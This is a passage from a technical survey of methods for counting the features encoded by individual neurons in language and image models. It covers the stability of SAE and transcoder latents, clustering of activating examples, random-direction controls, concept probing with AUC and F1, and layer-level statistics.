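A simple way to test a learned feature list is to retrain the SAE or transcoder from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) did this with SAEs of 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. They conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete inventory of the features a model uses.

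Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with their TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A latent counts as recurring if the other run has a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

| Latents in the transcoder | Recur in the other run | Match a neuron | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
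| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 30% of the latents in the smallest transcoder recur when it is trained with a different random seed, compared with about 2% in the largest. If we assign each latent to one of the layer's 10,240 neurons, the average neuron has about three features with the smallest transcoder and about 100 with the largest. If we count only latents that recur, the average rises from about one to about two. Nearly all of the growth in the first count therefore comes from latents that don't recur.

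Many of these latents had also changed little during training. In a pair of TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents each, the encoders of latents without a matching neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. A count based on such encoder weights would partly reflect those starting values.

The training method affects how severe this is. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned activation threshold. Of 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 matched a neuron. Tens of thousands of latents were therefore stable without being near-copies of a neuron, so neuron matches are not the only reliable latents. The researchers cannot yet explain these other stable latents. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

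A latent that doesn't recur across training runs may still reflect real structure in the activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, differing only in their random seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, with many appearing in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents lay in a lower-dimensional subspace that was much the same in every run, but the SAEs divided it along different directions.

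Rotating the latents between runs can change a neuron's feature count. Suppose a neuron has entries of 0.5 and 0 for two perpendicular latents in one run, and a second run rotates both latents by 45 degrees within the same plane, so the entries become 0.35 and 0.35. At a threshold of 0.25, the neuron's count goes from one to two, and at 0.45 it goes from one to zero. The sum of the squared entries is 0.25 in both runs. For a group of unstable latents, this sum is safer to report than the number of entries above a threshold.

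Another option is to count only latents that recur in most runs. The latents this excludes seem to matter less, at least in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents affected reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. They also pooled latents from several runs, merged near-duplicates and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes how SAEs are trained, and reports that latents in one run then have closer counterparts in another, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

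Stability doesn't guarantee that each latent is one feature. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) show that an SAE that may use only a few latents at a time can reduce its error by using one latent for several concepts that often occur together. They trained an SAE with three latents on data with four concepts. The latents started out nearly aligned with single concepts and rotated toward mixtures as the error fell.

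They score such mixtures by taking 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between a latent and its closest true concept, averaged over all latents. A latent that matches one concept scores 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. When we count latents, we record one feature instead of two for a neuron that carries the mixed latent. Retraining with a new seed may not reveal the mistake, because the mixture comes from the data and the limit on active latents, which are the same in every run. The score requires knowing the true concepts, so we can use it to find this error in a toy model but not directly in a language model.

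## Counting from the examples that activate a neuron

We can count a neuron's features without an SAE or transcoder by counting the kinds of input that activate it. The usual procedure is to collect activating examples, represent each as a vector, cluster the vectors, count the clusters, and check that each cluster reflects something the neuron responds to. Every step involves a choice that can change the count.

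Five methods illustrate the options. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) were first applied to language models. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) and the Polysemanticity Index (Gupta and Kumar) analyse image networks. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), the most recent, covers both.

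| Source | Main models | Examples per neuron | Vector for each example | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues | ResNet-34, -50 and -101 | 100 highest | Contributions of earlier units | 2 |
| Foote | GPT-2 small | First 100 above 75% of maximum | Contributions of input coordinates | Depends on a distance cut-off |
| Kopf and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 from the top 1% | Embedding of the whole text | 5 |
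| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50 | 50 highest | CLIP embedding of an image patch | Best of 2 to 5 |
| Bağcı and colleagues | DINOv2, an image transformer | 60,000 to 400,000 highest | Contributions of earlier units | Depends on density and a minimum size |

### Collecting the examples

The range of activations we sample from works like the weight threshold in the previous section. Neuron Q in that section's three-neuron layer had entries of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for five features. Suppose each input contains one feature, with a strength between 0 and 1, and Q's activation is the strength times Q's entry for that feature. This makes Q's maximum activation 0.6.

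| Examples we keep | Features among them | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% of maximum (0.54) | F2 | 1 |
| Above 75% (0.45) | F2, F3 | 2 |
| Above 25% (0.15) | F2, F3, F4 | 3 |
| Above 10% (0.06) | All five | 5 |

It makes sense to sample only strong activations, because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes of their range, and because strong activations are easier to describe. Kopf and colleagues tested the second reason by having a language model write ten texts to fit each description of a neuron. They scored each description by the probability that one of its texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. With five descriptions per neuron in GPT-2 XL, the best one scored 0.85 on average, whether the descriptions came from the top 1% of activations or the top quarter. When they came from a lower quarter, the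 best one scored between 0.69 and 0.74. The best of five tries usually beats chance, and even five descriptions taken at random from other neurons reached 0.65, so the lower quarters yielded little usable information.

But examples from a narrow range of activations can make a neuron look cleaner than it is. In a sorting test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, neurons did as well as transcoder latents on top activations but worse across the full range.

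A similar effect appears in the results of Bağcı and colleagues, who split the units of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, into parts. They asked a language model to describe each part and predict which new texts would activate it. When activations above 1% of a part's maximum counted as active, the parts scored 75.9 out of 100, while two SAEs of similar size scored above 80. With the threshold at 25%, the parts scored 85.5, higher than every other method in the comparison.

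A small sample can also miss rare features, even ones that activate the neuron strongly. Foote found a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main kind of example outnumbered another kind by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 strong examples would miss the rare kind 67% of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it 14% of the time. To capture more variety, Foote kept the first 100 examples above 75% of the neuron's maximum activation instead of the 100 highest.

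Small samples also make comparisons between neurons unreliable. When Gupta and Kumar ranked neurons using 10 image patches per neuron, the result had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ranking from 50 patches. With 40 patches, the correlation was still only 0.42.

In a language model, we also have to decide whether an example is a token or a whole text. Kopf and colleagues average a neuron's activation over 512 tokens. A single activation of 10 adds about 0.02 to that average, so a text in which the neuron fires weakly but often can rank above one in which it fires strongly once. Foote instead uses the token on which the neuron fires and the text before it, which suits a neuron that detects a word or phrase better. For gated neurons, we also need separate samples for positive and negative activations.

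A reasonable compromise is to sample examples from several bands of activation and report a count for each band. A neuron with one cluster in its top band and four in a lower band has one strong feature and possibly several weak ones. A single count would not show this difference.

### Representing each example

The vectors should capture what made the neuron fire and leave out everything else in the input. One way to do this is to record how much each earlier unit contributed. If q is the vector of earlier activations and w holds the neuron's input weights, the contributions are

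c = (w₁q₁, w₂q₂, …)

The sum of these numbers and the bias is the neuron's value before its activation function. Foote uses this product, as do Bağcı and colleagues. Dreyer and colleagues instead multiply each earlier activation by the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to it. This gives the same product when the neuron is an active ReLU and a single layer of weights connects it to the earlier units.

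Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 2, 1 and 0 from four earlier units that detect snouts, wheels, edges and sky.

| Image | Earlier activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
| Car in a garage | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| Car under open sky | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 1, 0 |

If we compare the earlier activations, the car in the garage has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the cat and 0.43 with the other car. The sky makes the two cars less similar even though it has no effect on the neuron. If we compare contributions, the two cars have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0.2 with the cat, so we get one cluster for cats and one for cars.

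Real neurons show the same benefit. Across GPT-2 small, Foote found that multiplying by the neuron's weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Dreyer and colleagues compared clustering by contributions with clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, which an earlier method had used. In all three ResNets, contributions gave better-separated clusters, as measured with CLIP. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its layer's activations also changed with the aeroplanes and boats in the pictures.

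The alternative is to embed each example with an outside model. Gupta and Kumar use CLIP for image patches, and Kopf and colleagues use a sentence encoder for whole texts. This groups examples by similarities that people are likely to recognise, but the embeddings don't take into account what the neuron responded to. A neuron that detects a particular phrase could get separate clusters for the recipes, sports reports and legal notices that contain it. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron that seems to detect triangular shapes, including dog ears and the blades of toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, which suggests two features where there may be only one.

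Clustering by contributions can also split a single feature. Dreyer and colleagues assume that each feature reaches the neuron through its own set of earlier units. But a neuron for dog heads might receive input from one unit for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Its contributions would then form two clusters, although most people would count one feature.

Contributions also depend on the coordinates of the input, which is a less obvious problem. Foote's inputs come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Take a neuron with weights (1, 1) and the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both inputs give an activation of 2, but their contributions, (2, 0) and (0, 2), have a similarity of 0. Rotating everything by 45 degrees gives weights (1.41, 0) and inputs (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41). The activations are still 2, but both sets of contributions are now (2, 0), with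 a similarity of 1. The neuron would go from two clusters to one with no change in its behaviour.

Bağcı and colleagues avoid this problem because their inputs are the activations of MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. However, the units they split are the outputs of the MLP block's second matrix, which the model adds to the residual stream, so the count for each output depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Their method would also work on MLP neurons, but their published counts are not counts of features per MLP neuron.

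### Choosing the number of clusters

The simplest approach is to fix the number of clusters in advance. Dreyer and colleagues use k-means, which groups the examples around a chosen number of centres, and they choose two. This worked well for a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to printed letters and orcas. It worked badly for neurons 141 and 1177, which each seem to have three meanings, because two clusters can't separate three meanings.

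A fixed number of clusters also splits neurons that have only one feature. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measured how much the split helped by comparing CLIP distances between the two clusters with distances inside them. Of the 2,048 neurons in the layer, a few hundred showed a larger improvement than the rest, which suggests that they were more polysemantic. With three, four or five clusters, the examples inside each cluster became more alike, but the clusters often moved closer together. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that most neurons in the layer are rather monosemantic.

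Kopf and colleagues used five clusters and had a language model describe each one. They also tried other numbers of clusters on the GPT-2 XL neurons, using the same description score as before.

| Clusters | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The best description's score rises as clusters are added, partly because there are more chances to find a good one. The average score falls because many of the extra descriptions hardly predict the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, five descriptions scored 0.52 on average, which is close to chance, so having five descriptions doesn't show that a neuron has five features. We could count features by keeping only the descriptions that score clearly higher than random descriptions and merging those with the same meaning.

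Kopf and colleagues measure polysemanticity by the average similarity between a neuron's five descriptions rather than by a count. A low value means that the descriptions are diverse. Seven people who wrote their own descriptions for eight neurons and SAE latents broadly agreed with this measure. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, they rated the similarity of the descriptions at 0.40, compared with 0.38 from the automatic measure. The study covered only 60 neurons or latents in each model, so its results don't show how polysemanticity varies across a whole layer.

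The remaining methods let the number vary between neurons. Gupta and Kumar try two to five clusters and keep the number with the highest silhouette, which for each example is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an example's average distance to the other examples in its cluster, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the silhouette is 0.75. Among high-scoring neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50, the best number of clusters was usually two or three, and it was four or five for very few. But the silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so this search can never return a count of one. It also stops at five clusters, so it can't identify a neuron with dozens of features.

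Foote uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every example on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Merging stops when the remaining groups are more than 0.5 apart, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. This can produce any number of clusters, including one. A neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small has six clusters, two of which concern numbers of events. A slightly looser cut-off might merge those two. Because the method records every merge, we can see how the count changes with the cut-off without repeating the clustering.

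Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves scattered points unassigned. The user sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. Their results for one layer of DINOv2 show how much the settings matter.

| Examples per unit | Minimum cluster size | Average clusters per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 3.96 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.00 |
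| 400,000 | 750 | 11.41 |

The average count almost triples across the rows, even though the network is the same. This is partly because the minimum cluster size is a smaller share of a larger sample. To form a cluster, a feature must account for at least 1.7% of the examples in a sample of 60,000, but only 0.25% in a sample of 400,000. The larger sample also includes tokens that activate the neuron much less strongly. Bağcı and colleagues kept two tokens from each of about 1.3 million training images, so 60,000 examples are roughly the top 2% of these tokens, and 400,000 are the top 16%.

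They adjusted these settings so that the number of parts roughly matched the number of latents in the SAEs they compared against. That makes the comparison fair, but the average of eight therefore partly reflects a target they chose.

With 60,000 examples, HDBSCAN divided 673 of the layer's 768 units and left the other 95 undivided. If each undivided unit counts as one cluster, the divided units averaged about 4.4. The illustrated examples range from one cluster to eight, but the paper does not report how many units had each count, so we cannot compare the spread with a chance baseline.

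In the language models Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, the average was between 26 and 28 clusters per unit. We can't conclude that language models are more polysemantic than image models, because these runs used 100,000 examples, a minimum cluster size of 250 and a different rule for selecting clusters. The clusters also overlap in meaning. One Gemma unit had 24 clusters, including one for HTML tags and CSS classes and another for font styles in web design. Whether these count as one feature or two depends on how we define distinct features, and the clustering algorithm doesn't provide that definition.

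Quality scores don't settle the number either, because one score can improve with fewer, larger clusters while another gets worse. When Bağcı and colleagues raised the minimum cluster size from 100 to 1,000, a score for how alike each part's top images are rose from 58.0 to 62.7, but a score for how well a single concept predicts the part's activation across all images fell from 35.6 to 28.6.

### Checking the clusters

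Almost any large set of examples will form clusters, so we need evidence that a neuron's clusters reflect how it works. Bağcı and colleagues turn each cluster into a working part of the unit. If one cluster relies on an earlier unit much more than the others do, its part receives the whole weight from that unit. If a group of clusters stands out in this way, their parts share the weight equally. If no cluster or group stands out, all the parts share it equally.

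In the cat-and-car example, the neuron's weights are 2, 2, 1 and 0. The cat part gets weights of 2, 0, 0.5 and 0, and the car part gets 0, 2, 0.5 and 0. For the cat image, the parts give 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the neuron's original value of 3. The method also divides the bias, so the sum is exact for every input and the network's behaviour doesn't change.

The weights add up to the original however we divide them, so an exact sum can't show whether the number of parts is right. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared their parts with a random division of the same units. On the score for how alike the top images are, the original units got 36.2, the random parts 35.7 and the cluster-based parts 64.9, so the gain comes from the clusters and not just from having more parts. This supports the way they divide the units, but it doesn't establish the number of parts, since a division into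 four and one into eight could both pass the test.

They also changed the parts to see how this affected a model that describes images. For each object, such as a cake, they found the parts that most supported a "yes" when the model was asked whether the object was in the picture. In one setting, switching off these parts removed the object from 36% of the descriptions and kept 75% of the other objects. Switching off whole units removed the object from at most 19% of the descriptions and kept 78% of the others. The parts therefore separate some of the effects that the original units mixed together.

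Gupta and Kumar test their clusters against a null, the scores expected if there were no real structure. They calibrate each of the index's three scores (separation, match with labelled classes and distinctness of meaning) against its own null, then multiply them. The index distinguishes neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50 from null data with a score of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The index is also higher in that stage than in the one before.

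Two of these nulls are too weak to validate a count. For the separation score, they apply a random rotation to all the CLIP embeddings. A rotation preserves every distance, so the rotated examples have the same clusters as the originals. This null therefore can't be used to test whether the clusters are real, and it is hard to see how it could produce the perfect score they report for this part of the index.

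To get a null for how well the clusters match classes, they shuffle the cluster labels. But CLIP tends to place images of the same class close together, so clustering 50 randomly chosen images would also match classes better than shuffled labels do. A stronger null would be random patches clustered in the same way as the neuron's own patches.

Gupta and Kumar also ran a causal test on ten neurons. They took the patch of an image that most excited a neuron and replaced it with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They conclude that both clusters are causally relevant. But if both clusters were strong features of the neuron, we would expect a patch from either one to excite it. The drop could mean that a patch excites the neuron only in suitable surroundings, or that the other cluster is not a strong feature.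 Placing patches from each cluster on a neutral background would help distinguish these explanations.

### The random-direction control

A more basic worry is that top examples can look meaningful for something that isn't a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared neurons in the language model BERT with random directions in its activation space. A random direction assigns each text a number, as a neuron does, but the network has no unit for it. The top examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for neurons.

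The geometry of the activations helps explain why a direction chosen at random can appear to represent a single feature. Suppose that texts form 1,000 tight groups in activation space, each on one subject. In almost any direction, one group will lie furthest out, and the ten texts with the highest activations will probably all come from it. We would then count one feature for that direction, even though it separates many of the other groups poorly.

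The control undermines high counts as well as low ones. If we take more examples that activate a random direction, they will come from several groups, and a clustering algorithm will find those groups. The number of clusters then depends on how the texts are distributed and where we stop sampling, so we can't learn anything specific to a neuron from it.

To answer this objection, we need to run the whole procedure on random directions from the same layer. For an MLP neuron, we can replace its input weights with a random mixture of the layer's weight vectors, scale the mixture to a typical length and apply the same activation function. We then collect, represent and cluster examples with the same settings we used for the neurons. If neurons and random directions both average four clusters with a similar spread, the count of four comes from the data and the settings. If random directions average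 nine clusters and rarely have fewer than six, a neuron with four has fewer clusters than we would expect by chance.

The random tests described above don't replace this control, because they keep the same units or neurons. Bağcı and colleagues randomise how they divide each unit, and Kopf and colleagues randomise the texts in each neuron's clusters or the descriptions it receives. These tests can show that a division or description is better than a random one, but not that a neuron has more or fewer features than an arbitrary direction. The control matters especially for the units that Bağcı and colleagues split, which have no privileged basis and may not differ from random mixtures.

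The comparison should cover the full range of activations, because random directions already look coherent in their top examples. It should also use more than one set of texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the fact that a typical text collection covers only a small part of what people could write. A neuron might show one clear pattern in encyclopedia articles and a different one in novels, so someone who used only one of these collections would count one feature instead of two.

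## Counting with a list of labelled concepts

Clustering groups a neuron's activating examples first, and the groups are named afterwards. Researchers can also start with a list of named concepts, such as "French text" or "past-tense verb", and collect texts or images labelled for each one. They then test how well each neuron's activation alone separates the examples with a concept from those without it. A neuron's feature count is the number of concepts for which it passes this test.

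A common score for this test is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random example with the concept activates the neuron more than a random example without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose three French texts give activations of 5, 3 and 2, and four non-French texts give 4, 1, 0 and 0. The French text has the higher activation in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one French and one non-French text, so the AUC is 0.83. A neuron unaffected by French would score about 0.5. A score near 0 would mean that French reliably lowers the neuron's activation.

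*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) sets two conditions for a neuron to pass the test for a concept. The AUC must be above 0.7 or below 0.3, and the difference in ranks must be statistically significant at the 0.001 level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides that level by the number of tests. Without a correction, a neuron unrelated to any of 100 concepts would pass the significance test for five of them on average at the usual 5% level. The AUC threshold is also needed because a tiny difference becomes significant with enough examples.

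The result also depends on which examples without the concept are used for comparison. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with politicians. If every example is a person's name, we can't tell a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If the comparison examples are random tokens, we can't tell a neuron for politicians from one for people.

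### A count within the list

Gupta and Kumar object that labelled concepts measure how well a unit aligns with a fixed set, not what else it encodes. A neuron that responds to French and to chess gets a count of one if the list includes languages but no games. The count can also be too high, so it isn't a lower bound.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron for pets and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. Its AUC is 1 for "pet", 0.88 for "dog" and 0.80 for "cat", so a threshold of 0.7 counts three features where there is one. Removing "dog" and "cat" from the list would fix this case, but labels that merely tend to occur together cause the same problem.

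A neuron can even appear to encode a concept that it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular kinds of athlete, the one they found for ice hockey players turned out to be more of a Canada neuron. A list that included hockey players but not Canada would give this neuron a count of one, but for the wrong concept.

### Sparse probing in seven language models

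Gurnee and colleagues' method is called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use only k neurons. With k = 1, it picks out the single neuron that best predicts the label. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their main score was

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

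Precision, P, is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the concept's examples that the probe detects.

One neuron they found responds to French text. They recorded its activation on every token, which ruled out, for example, that it responds only to French nouns. In the smallest model, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average, while the loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. They think the neuron is monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove. It also fires on French names in non-French text, and it could respond to some feature too rare to appear in a sample.

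Their results for 21 compound words, such as "prime factors" and "social security", were very different. The comparison examples contained one of the two words without the other. Many single neurons separated a compound word from these examples almost perfectly, and better than random directions did. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

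One such neuron, in an early layer of the smallest model, responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 top-activating examples were the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A list of 21 compound words would miss most of this neuron's features, and so would its top examples.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons like the French one mainly in middle layers, and the compound-word neurons in early layers. They suggest that early layers combine tokens into a very large vocabulary of phrases. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so these features never occur together and can share neurons with little interference. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which is indirect evidence for this account because an idealised model of such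 sharing predicts the same pattern. Early and middle layers therefore differ partly in the kinds of concept they represent. A list of languages would make middle layers look much cleaner than early ones, but it would reveal little about the many features that share early neurons.

### Testing every neuron

Sparse probes are good at finding a few useful neurons, but counting features per neuron requires a result for every neuron. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe may use only one of them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of a common selection method, which chooses arbitrarily among correlated inputs.

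Testing neurons one by one can select very different neurons than a sparse probe does. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, only 5% to 19% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both. *ConceptTracer* (2026) tested every neuron-concept pair in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Fewer than 1% of neurons responded significantly and selectively to specific concepts, and sparse probes missed the most selective pairs.

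### How the score treats crowded neurons

The choice of score can reverse which neurons look polysemantic. Suppose each concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, no two concepts appear together, and a neuron fires with the same strength on every concept it encodes. The table gives the neuron's score for any one of those concepts. The balanced sample has equal numbers of examples with the concept and random examples without it.

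| Concepts the neuron encodes | AUC | F1, balanced sample | F1, natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

With an AUC threshold of 0.7, the counts are correct if the list contains every concept. With an F1 threshold of 0.5 at natural frequencies, the counts are 1, 2, 0 and 0, so the neurons that encode the most features appear to encode none.

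This doesn't make AUC the better score in general. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly removing half of a concept's labels, or by doubling the number of labels with random ones. A good score should fall in both cases. AUC, used as it is here, hardly changes when half the labels of a rare concept are removed, so it can't distinguish a neuron for dogs from a neuron for pets. F1, correlation and three other scores passed both tests. But the tests check whether a score measures how well one concept describes a neuron, and no single concept describes a polysemantic neuron well.

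F1 has the same weakness as AUC when concepts are much more common in the test data than in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. It therefore helps to report the count together with the share of a neuron's activations on ordinary text that the listed concepts explain.

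### Overlap between concepts

Another approach measures how many neurons different concepts share. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, list the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept. They then divide the number of neurons that appear on all the lists by the number that appear on at least one.

For four parts of speech in the language model Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38%. It fell to about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents and was lower still in one with 65,000. The most active units are therefore more specific to one concept in the SAEs than in the base model. For 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, the overlap in the base model was nearly 9%.

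The measure gives a percentage for a set of concepts, not a count of concepts for each neuron. With four lists of 80 neurons, an overlap of 38% means that between 36 and 57 neurons are on all four. A neuron on only three lists adds nothing to the overlap. A neuron that is highly active on all text will be on every list, even if its activity doesn't differ between nouns and verbs. So a neuron on all four lists may encode all four concepts or none of them.

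We could count how many of the four lists each unit is on, but the average count would be the same whatever the model had learned. Four lists of 80 always have 320 entries, and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 of these units, so the average would be 0.14. The units are also components of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, rather than MLP neurons.

Fereidouni and colleagues call the overlap measure coarse and add a separability score, which measures from 0 to 1 how much a neuron's activations differ between concepts. For parts of speech, the score averages 0.34 in the base model, 0.54 in the smaller SAE and 0.60 in the larger one. A high score doesn't imply a low count, because a neuron can respond to four unrelated concepts and still separate them if each has its own range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports this pattern in language models.

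### A high score without a matching feature

Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the compound-word test to 1,500 two-word phrases. They chose the most strongly associated word pairs among those that occur at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text. Each phrase had 1,600 examples and 1,600 comparison texts that contained only one of its words.

The reported mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons probably comes from probes that combine several neurons. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the mean AUC was between 0.982 and 0.991 with eight neurons per probe, but between 0.854 and 0.891 with one. Even the single-neuron means are well above a pass mark of 0.7.

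They then took the best single neuron for each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the best transcoder latents. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 0.6% for neurons and 21.7% for latents. Another transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC but matched only 2.6% of the phrases, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee a match even for latents.

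This is partly because the phrases are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of a phrase's occurrences and on 1% of all other tokens, including those in the comparison texts. Its AUC is about 0.95. If the phrase occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens, the neuron fires on it 2,700 times and on other text about ten million times, so only about one firing in 3,700 involves the phrase. The test doesn't show this because half of its examples contain the phrase.

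A neuron that separates "social security" from "social media" and "airport security" may respond to a much broader feature, such as government programmes, without encoding the phrase. A count based on AUC would then add a separate feature for each government programme on the list.

But the top-example check is too strict for counting features. A neuron has only one top example, so if it encodes hundreds of phrases, that example will normally match just one of them. The "prime factors" neuron would fail the check, even though it responds to that phrase. The result shows that the phrases are almost never the neurons' strongest features, but some could be among their weaker ones. To find out, we would need to compare the phrase with a broad sample of other text that activates the neuron, and test whether changing the activation affects what the model does with the phrase.

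The same caution applies to results that favour neurons. On 113 more ordinary tasks, such as detecting sentiment or toxic language, the best single neurons scored at least as well as the best transcoder latents in every model that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. They warn that some of these neurons may only correlate with the concept being tested and represent something else when they are most active.

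Intervening can also reveal effects that the labels miss. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on two language models' activations for them. Most latents predicted only one of the four concepts, although predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten latents. Yet changing the activation of the best latent for one concept often changed the model's output on several others. A neuron that behaves this way has a count of one according to the labels, but may have a higher count under a causal definition.

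## Judging how uneven a layer is

Any rule for counting features gives a list of numbers for a layer, one per neuron. Suppose ten neurons have counts of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30. The last neuron has 60% of the total, which pulls the mean up to 5, while the median is 2. Eight of the ten neurons are below the mean.

A fourth summary, the variance divided by the mean, allows a comparison with chance. The variance here is 71.2, so the ratio is about 14. Under the chance baseline described earlier, in which each feature lands on one random neuron, the expected ratio for m neurons is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.9 for ten neurons and almost exactly 1 for a wide layer.

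The table compares this layer with two others that have the same mean.

| Counts | Mean | Median | Share of fullest neuron | Variance / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | 5 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 30 | 5 | 2 | 60% | 14.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 5.0 |

In the last layer, the median and mean are both 5, but no neuron has a count near 5. A histogram shows the two groups, so it should come before the summaries.

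The ratio can also depend on a single neuron. If we drop the neuron with 30 features from the second layer, the ratio falls from 14.2 to 0.88, which is what chance would give, so the other nine neurons are ordinary. For this reason, it helps to report the ratio both with and without the fullest neurons.

By chance alone, the ratio has a standard deviation of about √(2/m) in a layer of m neurons, which is 0.45 for ten neurons and 0.02 for 4,096. A ratio of 1.3 is therefore unremarkable in the ten-neuron layer, but in the 4,096-neuron layer it is more than ten standard deviations above the value expected by chance.

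Comparing the ratio between layers takes more care, because it grows with the mean. If neurons differ in how likely they are to receive a feature, the expected ratio is about

1 + μv

where μ is the mean count and v is the variance of those likelihoods after we scale them to average 1. When half the neurons are three times as likely as the rest to receive a feature, v is 0.25. The ratio is then 3.5 with ten features per neuron but only 1.5 with two, although the neurons are equally unequal in both cases. Subtracting 1 from the ratio and dividing by the mean recovers 0.25 for both.

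The share held by the fullest neuron has the opposite problem, since it shrinks as a layer gets wider. For a wide layer, the share held by the fullest 1% of neurons is more useful. With 4,096 neurons and a mean count of 8, those 41 neurons would hold about 2% of the total by chance.

### The TinyStories histogram

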